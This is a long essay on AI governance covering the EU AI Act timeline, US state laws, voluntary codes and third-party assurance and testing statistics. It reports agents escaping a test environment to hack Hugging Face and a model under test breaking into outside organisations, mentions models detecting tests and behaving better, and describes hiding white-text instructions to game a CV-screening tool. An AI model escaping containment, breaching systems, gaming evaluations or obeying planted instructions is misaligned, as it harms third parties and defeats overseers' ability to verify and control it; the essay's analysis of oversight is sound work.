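Hagemann, Skees and Thierer go further than Marchant in defending soft law. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, they argue that it has already become the main way the US governs new technology, including driverless cars and drones, and that hard law will continue to give way to it. Thierer (2022) argues in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* that handing the work to agencies doesn't help much, because they are overwhelmed too.

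Thierer also links the pacing problem to the Collingridge dilemma, in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). The dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control while it is new and nobody knows its effects, and much harder to control once they are clear. A faster parliament would ease the pacing problem but not solve the dilemma, because it would still be legislating without knowing the effects.

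AI advances unusually fast. The first report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, as summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), estimated that AI agents' capacity on software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, their capacity would grow between 35-fold and 500-fold during a three-year legislative process.

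### The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The EU's AI Act took longer than that. The dates below come mainly from *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices apply, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, but without fines |
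| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and the Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban applies, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring apply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply (originally 2 August 2027) |

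The EU's AI Act was proposed 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, describes the EU's policymakers as largely blindsided. They added the chapter during negotiations, so the slow process helped in this case. If the EU had finished in 18 months, the law would have had no rules designed for the models behind chatbots.

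The later postponements are harder to defend. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it took effect on 27 July. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The vendor of a CV-screening tool now has until December 2027 to comply, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

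Critics who think the Act is too strict are also dissatisfied with the changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postponed most of those demands instead of revising them.

### Leaving the detail to standards

A common answer to the pacing problem is for the law to set lasting goals and leave the detail to technical standards, which experts can revise without a vote in parliament. The AI Act does this. Authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to the harmonised standards that cover them, meaning standards the EU has requested and officially listed.

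In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, which covers a provider's quality management system, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers instead to a code of practice, which doesn't bring the same legal presumption.

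The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the Digital Omnibus. The EU had moved the work of setting detailed requirements out of parliament, but that work was still slow, and the EU then postponed the legal duties that depended on it. Broad goals work better when a court or agency can apply them without waiting for detailed standards, as the FTC does when it applies the general law on deception to claims about AI.

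### The first months of enforcement

Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model before release, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

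The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The first serious cases concern two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model under test broke into three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, as Gao reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). His complaint is more about information than expertise, since officials can't act on an incident they haven't heard about, however well they understand AI.

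Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Office asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. By 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings, but *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so that month or in January.

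The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking believe the companies may still have failed in their duty to assess risks. Exempting research made more sense when a model under test could do little harm outside the laboratory. If the lawyers are right, the rules were out of date before the EU could enforce them.

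The cases are evidence that national law can reach global companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, but both sell in the EU, so they have to answer its regulator. A country with a small market has less leverage, because a developer could stop selling there.

Enforcement of the high-risk rules will depend more on national authorities, and many governments are behind schedule. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025.

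### Faster laws in California and New York

Two US states have passed laws on frontier AI much more quickly. Both laws place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Passed by the legislature | September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
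| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Must publish and follow one | Must publish and follow one |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. It took effect less than a year after it was introduced, which is evidence that legislatures are not always too slow for AI. But an earlier attempt had failed. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Counting from SB 1047's introduction, California took almost two years to bring a law into force.

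The states moved quickly partly because they required little beyond the safety frameworks that the largest developers already published, and they left most of the content to the companies. The EU tried to specify what makes a high-risk system safe, which has taken far longer. A legislature can quickly require companies to be open about what they do, but it will struggle to decide as quickly how safe a model must be.

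Even a short law can include details that become outdated. SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. If developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing power, dangerous models could fall below that threshold. The law requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

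### Stalemate in Congress

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of AI models. It has come closer to blocking state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

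Supporters of pre-empting state AI laws reasonably complain about the cost of complying with them. A developer in both California and New York faces two deadlines for reporting the same incident, and more states are likely to add their own. But banning these laws without a federal replacement would save companies money by leaving the public without the protection of specific rules.

Proposals for mandatory safety reviews have made no progress so far. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for evaluation before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Congress hasn't passed it. Tanner and colleagues point out that the June 2026 executive order on frontier models instead limits the government's voluntary early access to 30 days and expressly rules out mandatory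 licensing or clearance.

A newer bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That may have improved the bill's prospects, though the president can still veto it.

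### Promised laws that did not arrive

Other governments have announced AI laws and then failed to pass them. Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, but the bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session.

In the UK, the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. By January 2026 the country still relied on its five non-statutory principles. Experts interviewed by Computer Weekly disagreed about whether the delay was hurting the companies it was supposed to help. Fraser Raleigh of the consultancy SEC Newgate said the light approach hadn't held back adoption, but Mark Pestridge of the data-centre company Telehouse said many boards were pausing large projects until they knew how the UK's rules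 would differ from those of the EU and US.

### How much of the delay is political

Canada's bill failed because of a political crisis unrelated to the speed of AI development. The pacing problem also doesn't account for lobbying, which is a more systematic cause of delay.

New York is the clearest example of industry pressure on binding law. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul spent six months negotiating changes while technology companies pressed her to weaken it, and the final fines are a tenth of the original amounts. In California, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it. Neither case proves that lobbying decided the outcome, since both governors had their own reasons to avoid driving AI companies away.

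Companies also use the pacing problem to argue against early legislation. Schiff quotes a letter in which industry groups warned that premature AI legislation could create "significant regulatory uncertainty". The groups may be right, but they also gain from delay.

The EU's record suggests that political will makes a good deal of difference to how quickly laws are agreed. The EU took more than three years to agree the AI Act but only eight months to agree a law postponing parts of it. The comparison is imperfect because an amendment is a simpler text, but the EU also had a deadline of 2 August 2026 and met it six days early.

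Political delay and technical delay also reinforce each other, because legislators who depend on companies to explain a technology are easier to persuade that a rule won't work.

### Whether codes weaken the demand for law

Voluntary codes may themselves slow legislation by letting legislators tell voters that somebody is dealing with the problem, and by making a new law look like an extra burden on companies that are already behaving well. Companies know this, and Marchant, who favours soft law, says standards for driverless cars have a chance of working because manufacturers want to avoid formal regulation that could cost them more. Eliantonio (2023), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*, warns that soft law can undermine parliaments when governments use it in place of legislation.

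The best direct evidence that voluntary programmes weaken support for strict regulation comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less supportive of strict government regulation when they learned that companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. This is worrying for AI, where governments try hard to persuade all the leading developers to sign the same pledge. But the experiments measured what people said about pollution, and AI might be different.

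US federal policy fits the claim. The White House commitments of 2023 were meant as a stopgap until regulation arrived, but more than three years later Congress hasn't passed any, and the government relies on another voluntary framework. However, Congress has failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, so it might well not have regulated AI even if no company had signed anything.

The evidence against the claim is also substantial. Public support for regulating AI held steady between 2022 and early 2025, while companies were signing many codes, and the EU passed its AI Act in the same period. SB 53 and the RAISE Act grew out of a voluntary practice.

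Voluntary codes probably influence what a law contains more than whether it passes. A legislature that copies existing practice can act quickly and face less opposition, but it is also likely to pass a law that requires little more than companies were already doing.

### When waiting is worth it

Some writers think it is better to legislate late. A Lawfare article argues that policymakers are much more likely to go wrong by rushing than by waiting too long, because mistakes in a statute can outlast the technology it was written for. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, borrows from finance the idea that keeping an option open is valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and more information is coming.

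An example shows when this works. Suppose a proposed AI rule has a 50% chance of being well designed, in which case it brings benefits worth 10 a year. Otherwise, it does damage worth 6 a year. The legislature considers the effects over ten years.

| What the legislature does | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Passes the rule now and never repeals it | 20 |
| Waits two years, learns whether the rule would work, and passes it only if so | 40 |
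| Waits two years, learns nothing, and passes it anyway | 16 |
| Passes it now, and repeals it after two years if it isn't working | 44 |

Waiting doubles the value of the rule, from 20 to 40, but only if the legislature learns something in the meantime. If it learns nothing, it loses two years of expected benefit. A rule that legislators can easily drop is worth the most, because they get the benefits early and can limit the damage. In practice, they rarely repeal laws that easily. An expiry date would help, and the *Lawfare* article recommends limiting how long AI rules last.

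The example also assumes that two years without a rule would do only modest harm. That may hold for a biased CV-screening tool, whose victims a court could compensate later, but it is a poor assumption for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. In its report, the UN panel similarly warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

### Checks that can start before the law

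Legislators who wait need evidence in the meantime, and voluntary codes mostly don't provide it. Independent checks could, even before any law requires them. For example, a buyer could ask for an outside test of a CV-screening tool now. The vendor could later use the test records to help show that the tool meets the EU's high-risk rules, provided the assessor had recorded the version tested, the method and the criteria.

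Such checks would still be useful once a law is in force. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, a group of non-profits and researchers object that the AI Act's most demanding duties for frontier developers rely on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has so few evaluators of its own that it would find this easier if competent outside assessors already existed.

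In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring annual outside audits of frontier developers, while California and Virginia took steps towards registering or licensing auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developing experienced auditors and reliable tests takes longer than making audits compulsory, so that work has to begin while audits are still voluntary.

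## How assurance turns a promise into evidence

An outside check gives people good reason to believe a company only if six things are in place: a claim, criteria to judge it by, access to evidence, an independent judgement, a report with a stated scope, and a decision by someone who relies on the report. If any of these is missing, outsiders may be no better informed, even if the assessor does everything else well.

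### From claim to decision

Suppose a vendor advertises its CV-screening tool as fair. Brown (2026), who writes for the audit firm BABL AI, points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that nobody can audit a claim like that. A vendor that never defines "fair" can answer any bad result by saying it meant something else. An assessor could audit a claim that the tool selects men and women at rates within a set tolerance of each other.

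Even a clearer claim, such as "the tool doesn't put women at a disadvantage", needs criteria. One might be that CVs differing only in the applicant's sex score within one point of each other. Another might be that the tool shortlists men and women at similar rates. If the women applying have taken more career breaks than the men, a tool that marks people down for breaks could pass the first and fail the second. Unless the parties fix the criteria in advance, the vendor can wait for the results and choose the criterion its tool meets.

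Accountants have a long-standing international standard, ISAE 3000, for assurance on matters other than past financial results. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the criteria an assurance provider uses must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's users.

Access to evidence is harder to arrange, because the evaluator and the company both have secrets. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain that usually either the evaluator hands over its test questions, which the company could use to train its model, or the company hands over the model's weights and risks losing its most valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods protected evaluators' secrets especially badly.

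In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners tried a way round this. The test questions and the weights of a small Gemini model went into a secure, encrypted area of a Google computer. According to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, which supplied the software, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. The evaluators still had to take some things on trust. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that they couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and that the assurance that the area was secure came from Google's own services.

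An assessor without enough access can do little more than repeat what the company says. Under ISAE 3000, assessors must turn down a job if they expect the client's restrictions to prevent them from reaching a conclusion. If they discover the problem later, they may have to qualify their conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

Somebody independent of the vendor then has to judge what the evidence shows. Otherwise, the bank is reading the vendor's opinion under an assessor's name. Suppose the CV tool's scores for men and women differ by 0.2 points for most jobs but by 1.4 points for senior ones. An assessor who wants more work from the vendor may be tempted to report only the average and pass the tool.

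The report has to make clear what the assessor examined. A pass is of little use to a bank that receives CVs in Polish if the assessor tested an older version of the tool on CVs in English. Scope also matters in accident investigations. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, investigators from METR used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But MINT Research reports that the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so readers can't learn from METR's report whether OpenAI's training is likely to produce it again.

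Readers also need to know how thorough the assessment was. ISAE 3000 distinguishes between two levels of assurance, which a hurried reader could easily confuse. With *reasonable assurance*, the assessor has done enough work to give a positive opinion, such as "the tool meets the criteria". With *limited assurance*, the assessor has done less work and says only that they found nothing to suggest that the tool fails the criteria.

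Finally, someone has to be able to act on the report. *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, explains that an engagement counts as assurance only if the report has at least one intended user besides the party responsible for the subject matter. In the double-blind pilot, one of the evaluators, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), gave its results to Google in confidence. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method could work but not how safe the model was.

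Publication alone may not be enough either. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that AI audits rarely hold organisations to account. The bank can make its own check affect the purchase by deciding, before it reads the report, which results would stop it from buying the tool.

### Meeting a standard and looking for trouble

*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), divides assurance into two kinds. *Compliance assurance* compares a system, organisation or person with an existing standard. *Risk assurance* is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what could go wrong.

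For the CV tool, a compliance assessor might check whether the gap between men's and women's scores stays within one point. A risk assessor would run tests that no standard mentions, and might discover that applicants can raise their scores by hiding instructions to the model in white text. The tool could pass the compliance check and still have this fault.

Compliance assurance makes vendors comparable because they all take the same test. But it needs clear and measurable standards, and CDEI considered the lack of them the main barrier in 2021. The EU's late standards for high-risk systems suggest that this lack is still a serious barrier. Risk assurance can start without a standard, but its results are harder to interpret because a clean report may mean that the system is robust or that the assessor didn't think of the right attack.

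CDEI regards independence as essential for compliance assurance but not strictly necessary for risk assurance. A company can reasonably assess its own risks when it wants to find and fix its weaknesses. But if the vendor uses its own risk assessment to persuade the bank to buy, the bank has grounds to doubt it, because the vendor has an interest in the sale.

Each kind of assurance can improve the other. Once risk assessors have found the white-text trick, a standards body can add a test for it, and compliance assessors can then run that test on every tool on the market.

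### What tests, audits and certificates can support

| | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | How one version behaved on the inputs tested | Other versions and inputs, and what the company does when it finds a fault |
| Audit of company practices | Whether the company followed its procedures in the cases examined | Whether those procedures make its systems safe |
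| Management-system certification | Whether the organisation has the policies, responsibilities and reviews that a standard calls for | How any particular system behaves |

Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, belong in the last row of the table, so a buyer worried that a tool is biased still needs test results.

But testing alone would miss a lot. A vendor might submit a carefully tuned version and then update it every week without checking it again, which an audit of its release records could catch. Kim and colleagues therefore combine interviews about how an organisation built a system with an examination of the system's data, models and results. They have tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They treat process and results as complementary but incomplete signals. They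 don't claim to show that good processes cause good results, and they say that proving this would take long studies across many fields.

None of these checks can prove that a system will never fail, or rule out a use that nobody anticipated. They also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Testing might show that the tool wrongly rejects one good applicant in a hundred, but the bank, its regulator and the public have to decide whether that is tolerable.

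### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose an assessor runs the tool on 300 applications, chosen at random from the kind it will handle in practice, and the tool makes no serious mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no serious mistakes is (1 − *p*)^300, which is 4.9% when *p* is 1%. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

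A tool that fails once in every 1,000 uses would get through 300 tests without a failure 74% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the failure rate is zero or close to it.

When none of *n* patients shows a particular side effect, drug researchers put the upper limit on its rate at about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from such a result that the drug doesn't cause the side effect. An AI assessor can use the same arithmetic to work out how many tests without a failure are needed to support a given limit on a system's failure rate.

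| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Clean tests needed | Expected failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 100 |

The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses to estimate risk after release. The numbers in the middle column apply only if no test fails. If one fails, the assessor would need 473 tests instead of 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

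Running enough safety tests is practical for common faults but not for very rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) found that eight sets of tests were large enough for frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophes.

Kaur also shows that a more revealing test can provide far more evidence than a larger one. If a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, its failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence about whether a harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If the attack succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would not change the odds that a model is unsafe.

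This arithmetic assumes that each test is a separate random draw from real use. Test sets often break this assumption. Suppose the 300 applications are really 30 CVs, each reworded ten times, and the tool gets either all ten versions of a CV right or all ten wrong. The assessor then has only 30 independent tests, and can rule out failure rates above about 10%, not 1%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't match the expected mix of uses. An assessor can give more weight to under-represented types of case, but can't correct for a type that the test set omits.

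Real use also differs from a random sample. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards will use it again and share it, so a request that made up one in 10,000 of the assessor's cases could become common within days. Failures with a shared cause also occur together. If the CV tool misreads a popular template, it will fail hundreds of applicants in the same week, even though the assessor was right about the average rate.

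Chatbots further complicate assurance because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, disagreed with the majority verdict from 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of runs even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Testing each prompt once systematically underestimated the risk.

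A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. More tests of the same kind would then add very little evidence, because every result would depend on whether the model had detected the test.

### The AI Assurance Levels

An assessor often needs to see more than a model's answers to deal with problems like these. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit of a frontier developer. MINT Research describes the proposal as the founding framework of AVERI, which Brundage leads.

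| Level | Access and evidence | Example of a conclusion | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months. Access to several versions of one system through its programming interface, some internal information, key staff interviews and the company's own statements | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | A short time, since an update can make it out of date |
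| AAL-2: moderate | Months. Partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, decision records and wider staff interviews | The assessor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for this model | While the system in use still matches the one examined |
| AAL-3: high | Years. Full access to models, staff and computing records, with continuous monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | While monitoring continues, until a major change |
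| AAL-4: very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | While continuous verification holds |

Brundage and colleagues want a conclusion to lapse when its assumptions stop being true, for example when the company gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. They don't give the levels fixed expiry dates.

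They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. When they wrote, they thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

The assurance level indicates how confident the assessor is in the audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. An assessor could conclude with high confidence in an AAL-3 audit that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

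The assurance levels recommended now mostly catch mistakes, not deception. At AAL-1 the assessor largely takes the company's word. At AAL-2 the assessor can discover carelessness, or that the company reported only its most favourable test results, but still assumes that nobody is hiding anything. That is a serious limitation if competition gives companies a reason to break their promises, as in the earlier payoff example, because a company that deliberately breaks a promise may also conceal it.

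An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. A developer might have strong safeguards on its public chatbot while its staff use a more capable model with hardly any. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should examine the whole company, although an AAL-1 audit can establish little beyond the system it covers.

### What a certificate is worth to a buyer

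Many buyers will see only a certificate, not the full report. How much they can learn from it depends on how often unsound products also get one. Suppose 1,000 products are on the market, half of them sound, and all the vendors apply for certification. Each of two certificates goes to 95% of the sound products, but the strict one also goes to 10% of the unsound products and the lenient one to 80%.

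| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Sound products that pass | 475 | 475 |
| Unsound products that pass | 50 | 400 |
| Share of certified products that are sound | 90% | 54% |

A buyer who starts out 50% confident in a product should be about 90% confident if it has the strict certificate, but only 54% confident if it has the lenient one. The lenient certificate provides almost no evidence, even though its assessors rarely reject a sound product. The same principle applies in Kaur's example of the skilled attack, where the evidence came from the difference between the results for safe and unsafe models.

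A buyer's confidence in a certified product should also depend on what share of products on the market are sound. If only a tenth were, even the strict certificate would raise that confidence to just 51%. Buyers therefore need a rough idea of this share as well as of how reliable the test is.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to explain what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad. They offer a price based on average quality, which may be too low for the sellers of good products. Those sellers leave, so average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

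CV-screening tools could have the same problem. Suppose a sound tool is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply, while an unsound one is worth 20 and costs 10. If half the tools are sound and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most 60. Vendors of sound tools can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Only unsound tools remain, and buyers will pay at most 20 for them. Better advertising doesn't help, because vendors of unsound tools can make the same claims.

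The strict certificate solves this problem. A certified tool is now worth 92 to a buyer on average, which covers the 70 it costs to supply a sound one and leaves 22 for the assessor's fee and the vendor's profit. With the lenient certificate, the average value is only 63, which is less than that cost, so the vendors of sound tools still leave.

### Assurance as a bridge to law

The argument for starting assurance before the law requires it has six premises:

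1. Assurance makes it easier for outsiders to see when a company breaks a promise. (Empirical)
2. Companies break fewer promises when outsiders can see them do it. (Empirical)
3. Assessors gradually develop criteria that others can share. (Empirical)
4. The work trains more assessors. (Empirical)
5. Legislators and regulators can then use those criteria and assessors. (Empirical)
6. These benefits are worth the risk that weak early checks will reassure people falsely. (A value judgement, though it depends partly on facts)

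If all of this is true, companies and their customers should build up voluntary assurance now to police today's codes and prepare for binding law.

The first premise is plausible, because an assessor with access can check promises that researchers working from public documents can't. But it depends on what the assessor may publish. If the report goes only to the developer in confidence, as in the double-blind pilot, the public can't see a breach. In the payoff example, the second premise holds only if a company loses enough when outsiders catch it breaking a promise, and assurance alone doesn't impose that penalty.

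The best evidence for the fifth premise is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation algorithms. According to Brown, whose firm lobbied for this approach, the European Commission modelled its audit rules on ISAE 3000 and demanded reasonable assurance, which allowed it to use an existing profession.

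Brown reports that in the same audits the large accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But they largely lacked criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each firm developed its own from the text of the law. Repeated audits don't produce common criteria unless somebody collects the methods, compares them and publishes the result. NIST, the US standards institute, plans to use its research with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

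Legislators are already looking for such criteria. In April 2026, Virginia's legislature told a state commission to study whether independent bodies could verify AI models, including whether measurable indicators of risk exist.

Brown observes that the people best able to examine an AI system often have little training in assurance, while those trained in assurance are often less able to examine an AI system. Working together on real audits is a sensible way for them to learn from each other, but nobody has yet shown that voluntary audits will produce enough competent assessors for a compulsory system.

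The last premise is the most debatable. A lenient scheme could spread quickly because it is easy to pass, and a legislature might take its popularity as a sign that the problem is under control. The experiments on environmental policy suggest that this could happen. An assurance scheme can reduce the risk by publishing its criteria and how many applicants fail, so that buyers and legislators can judge how much a pass means.

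## Voluntary testing and certification schemes

Companies can already choose between several schemes for checking AI products or the organisations behind them. Governments, standards bodies and start-ups run these schemes, which examine anything from a company's paperwork to the behaviour of a live system.

### Singapore's AI Verify toolkit

Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched AI Verify in 2022 and made it open source a year later. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, promotes it. A company works through 106 process checks, which the foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* groups under 11 principles such as transparency and fairness. The company provides evidence for each check. One transparency check, for example, requires an internal document setting out how the company will tell consumers about its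 AI. Separate software runs technical tests. The 2023 version couldn't test generative AI, but the foundation has since released tools for testing it and updated the process checks to cover it.

A company can do all of this itself or bring in an outside assessor. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explained that there was "no pass or fail" and that a company could decide who saw the report. That makes the toolkit more useful as an internal checklist than as evidence for a buyer. If the vendor of a CV-screening tool completed every check on its own, a bank buying the tool would still be relying on the vendor's word. The foundation had about 200 member organisations in 2025, according to its *What's next?*, but anyone can download the software, so membership is a poor guide to how many companies use it.

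### Testing 17 real applications

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these 33 organisations were in Singapore and the rest were in eight other places. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes applications including an airport chatbot, a hospital tool that summarises medical reports and a tool for screening job candidates. Each application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model.

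Fairly, the testing firm, used impact ratios to measure bias in the candidate-screening tool. These ratios compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

The first of the foundation's four main lessons was that it is difficult to decide what to test. Testers used off-the-shelf benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, because a general benchmark can't show whether a chatbot answers correctly from a particular company's documents. Standard metrics can also mislead. A "faithfulness" score may mean that the source supports everything in a summary, or only that the source contradicts nothing in it, and a summary with an invented detail might pass the looser version. A summary of a colonoscopy report could score well overall but be useless to a doctor because it gets the number of polyps wrong.

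Good test data was also scarce, which participants named as a major problem for 13 of the 17 applications. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but experts still had to annotate them before a computer could score the tool's answers.

Testers learned more when they could look inside an application. At the hospital, the firm SoftServe began by comparing the tool's final output with a medical expert's answers. It then tested whether the tool had extracted the right facts from the source reports, and ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see what follow-up it recommended. With all three results, the hospital could tell whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the reports or from misapplying the guideline.

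The last lesson was that when language models grade other models' output, their grades have to be checked against human judgement. Most testers used models as graders because human reviewers are too slow and expensive at scale. PwC, one of the testers, warned that a grader might be biased if it came from the same model family as the system under test, although PwC hadn't seen this happen.

Many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Choosing the tests used up much of that time, and most testers ran only a few hundred cases, which is too few to rule out rare failures. If failures are independent, catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. The co-founder of one testing firm underestimated this in a guest article in the foundation's report, writing that about 10,000 would be enough. That many prompts have only a 63% chance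 of producing even one failure.

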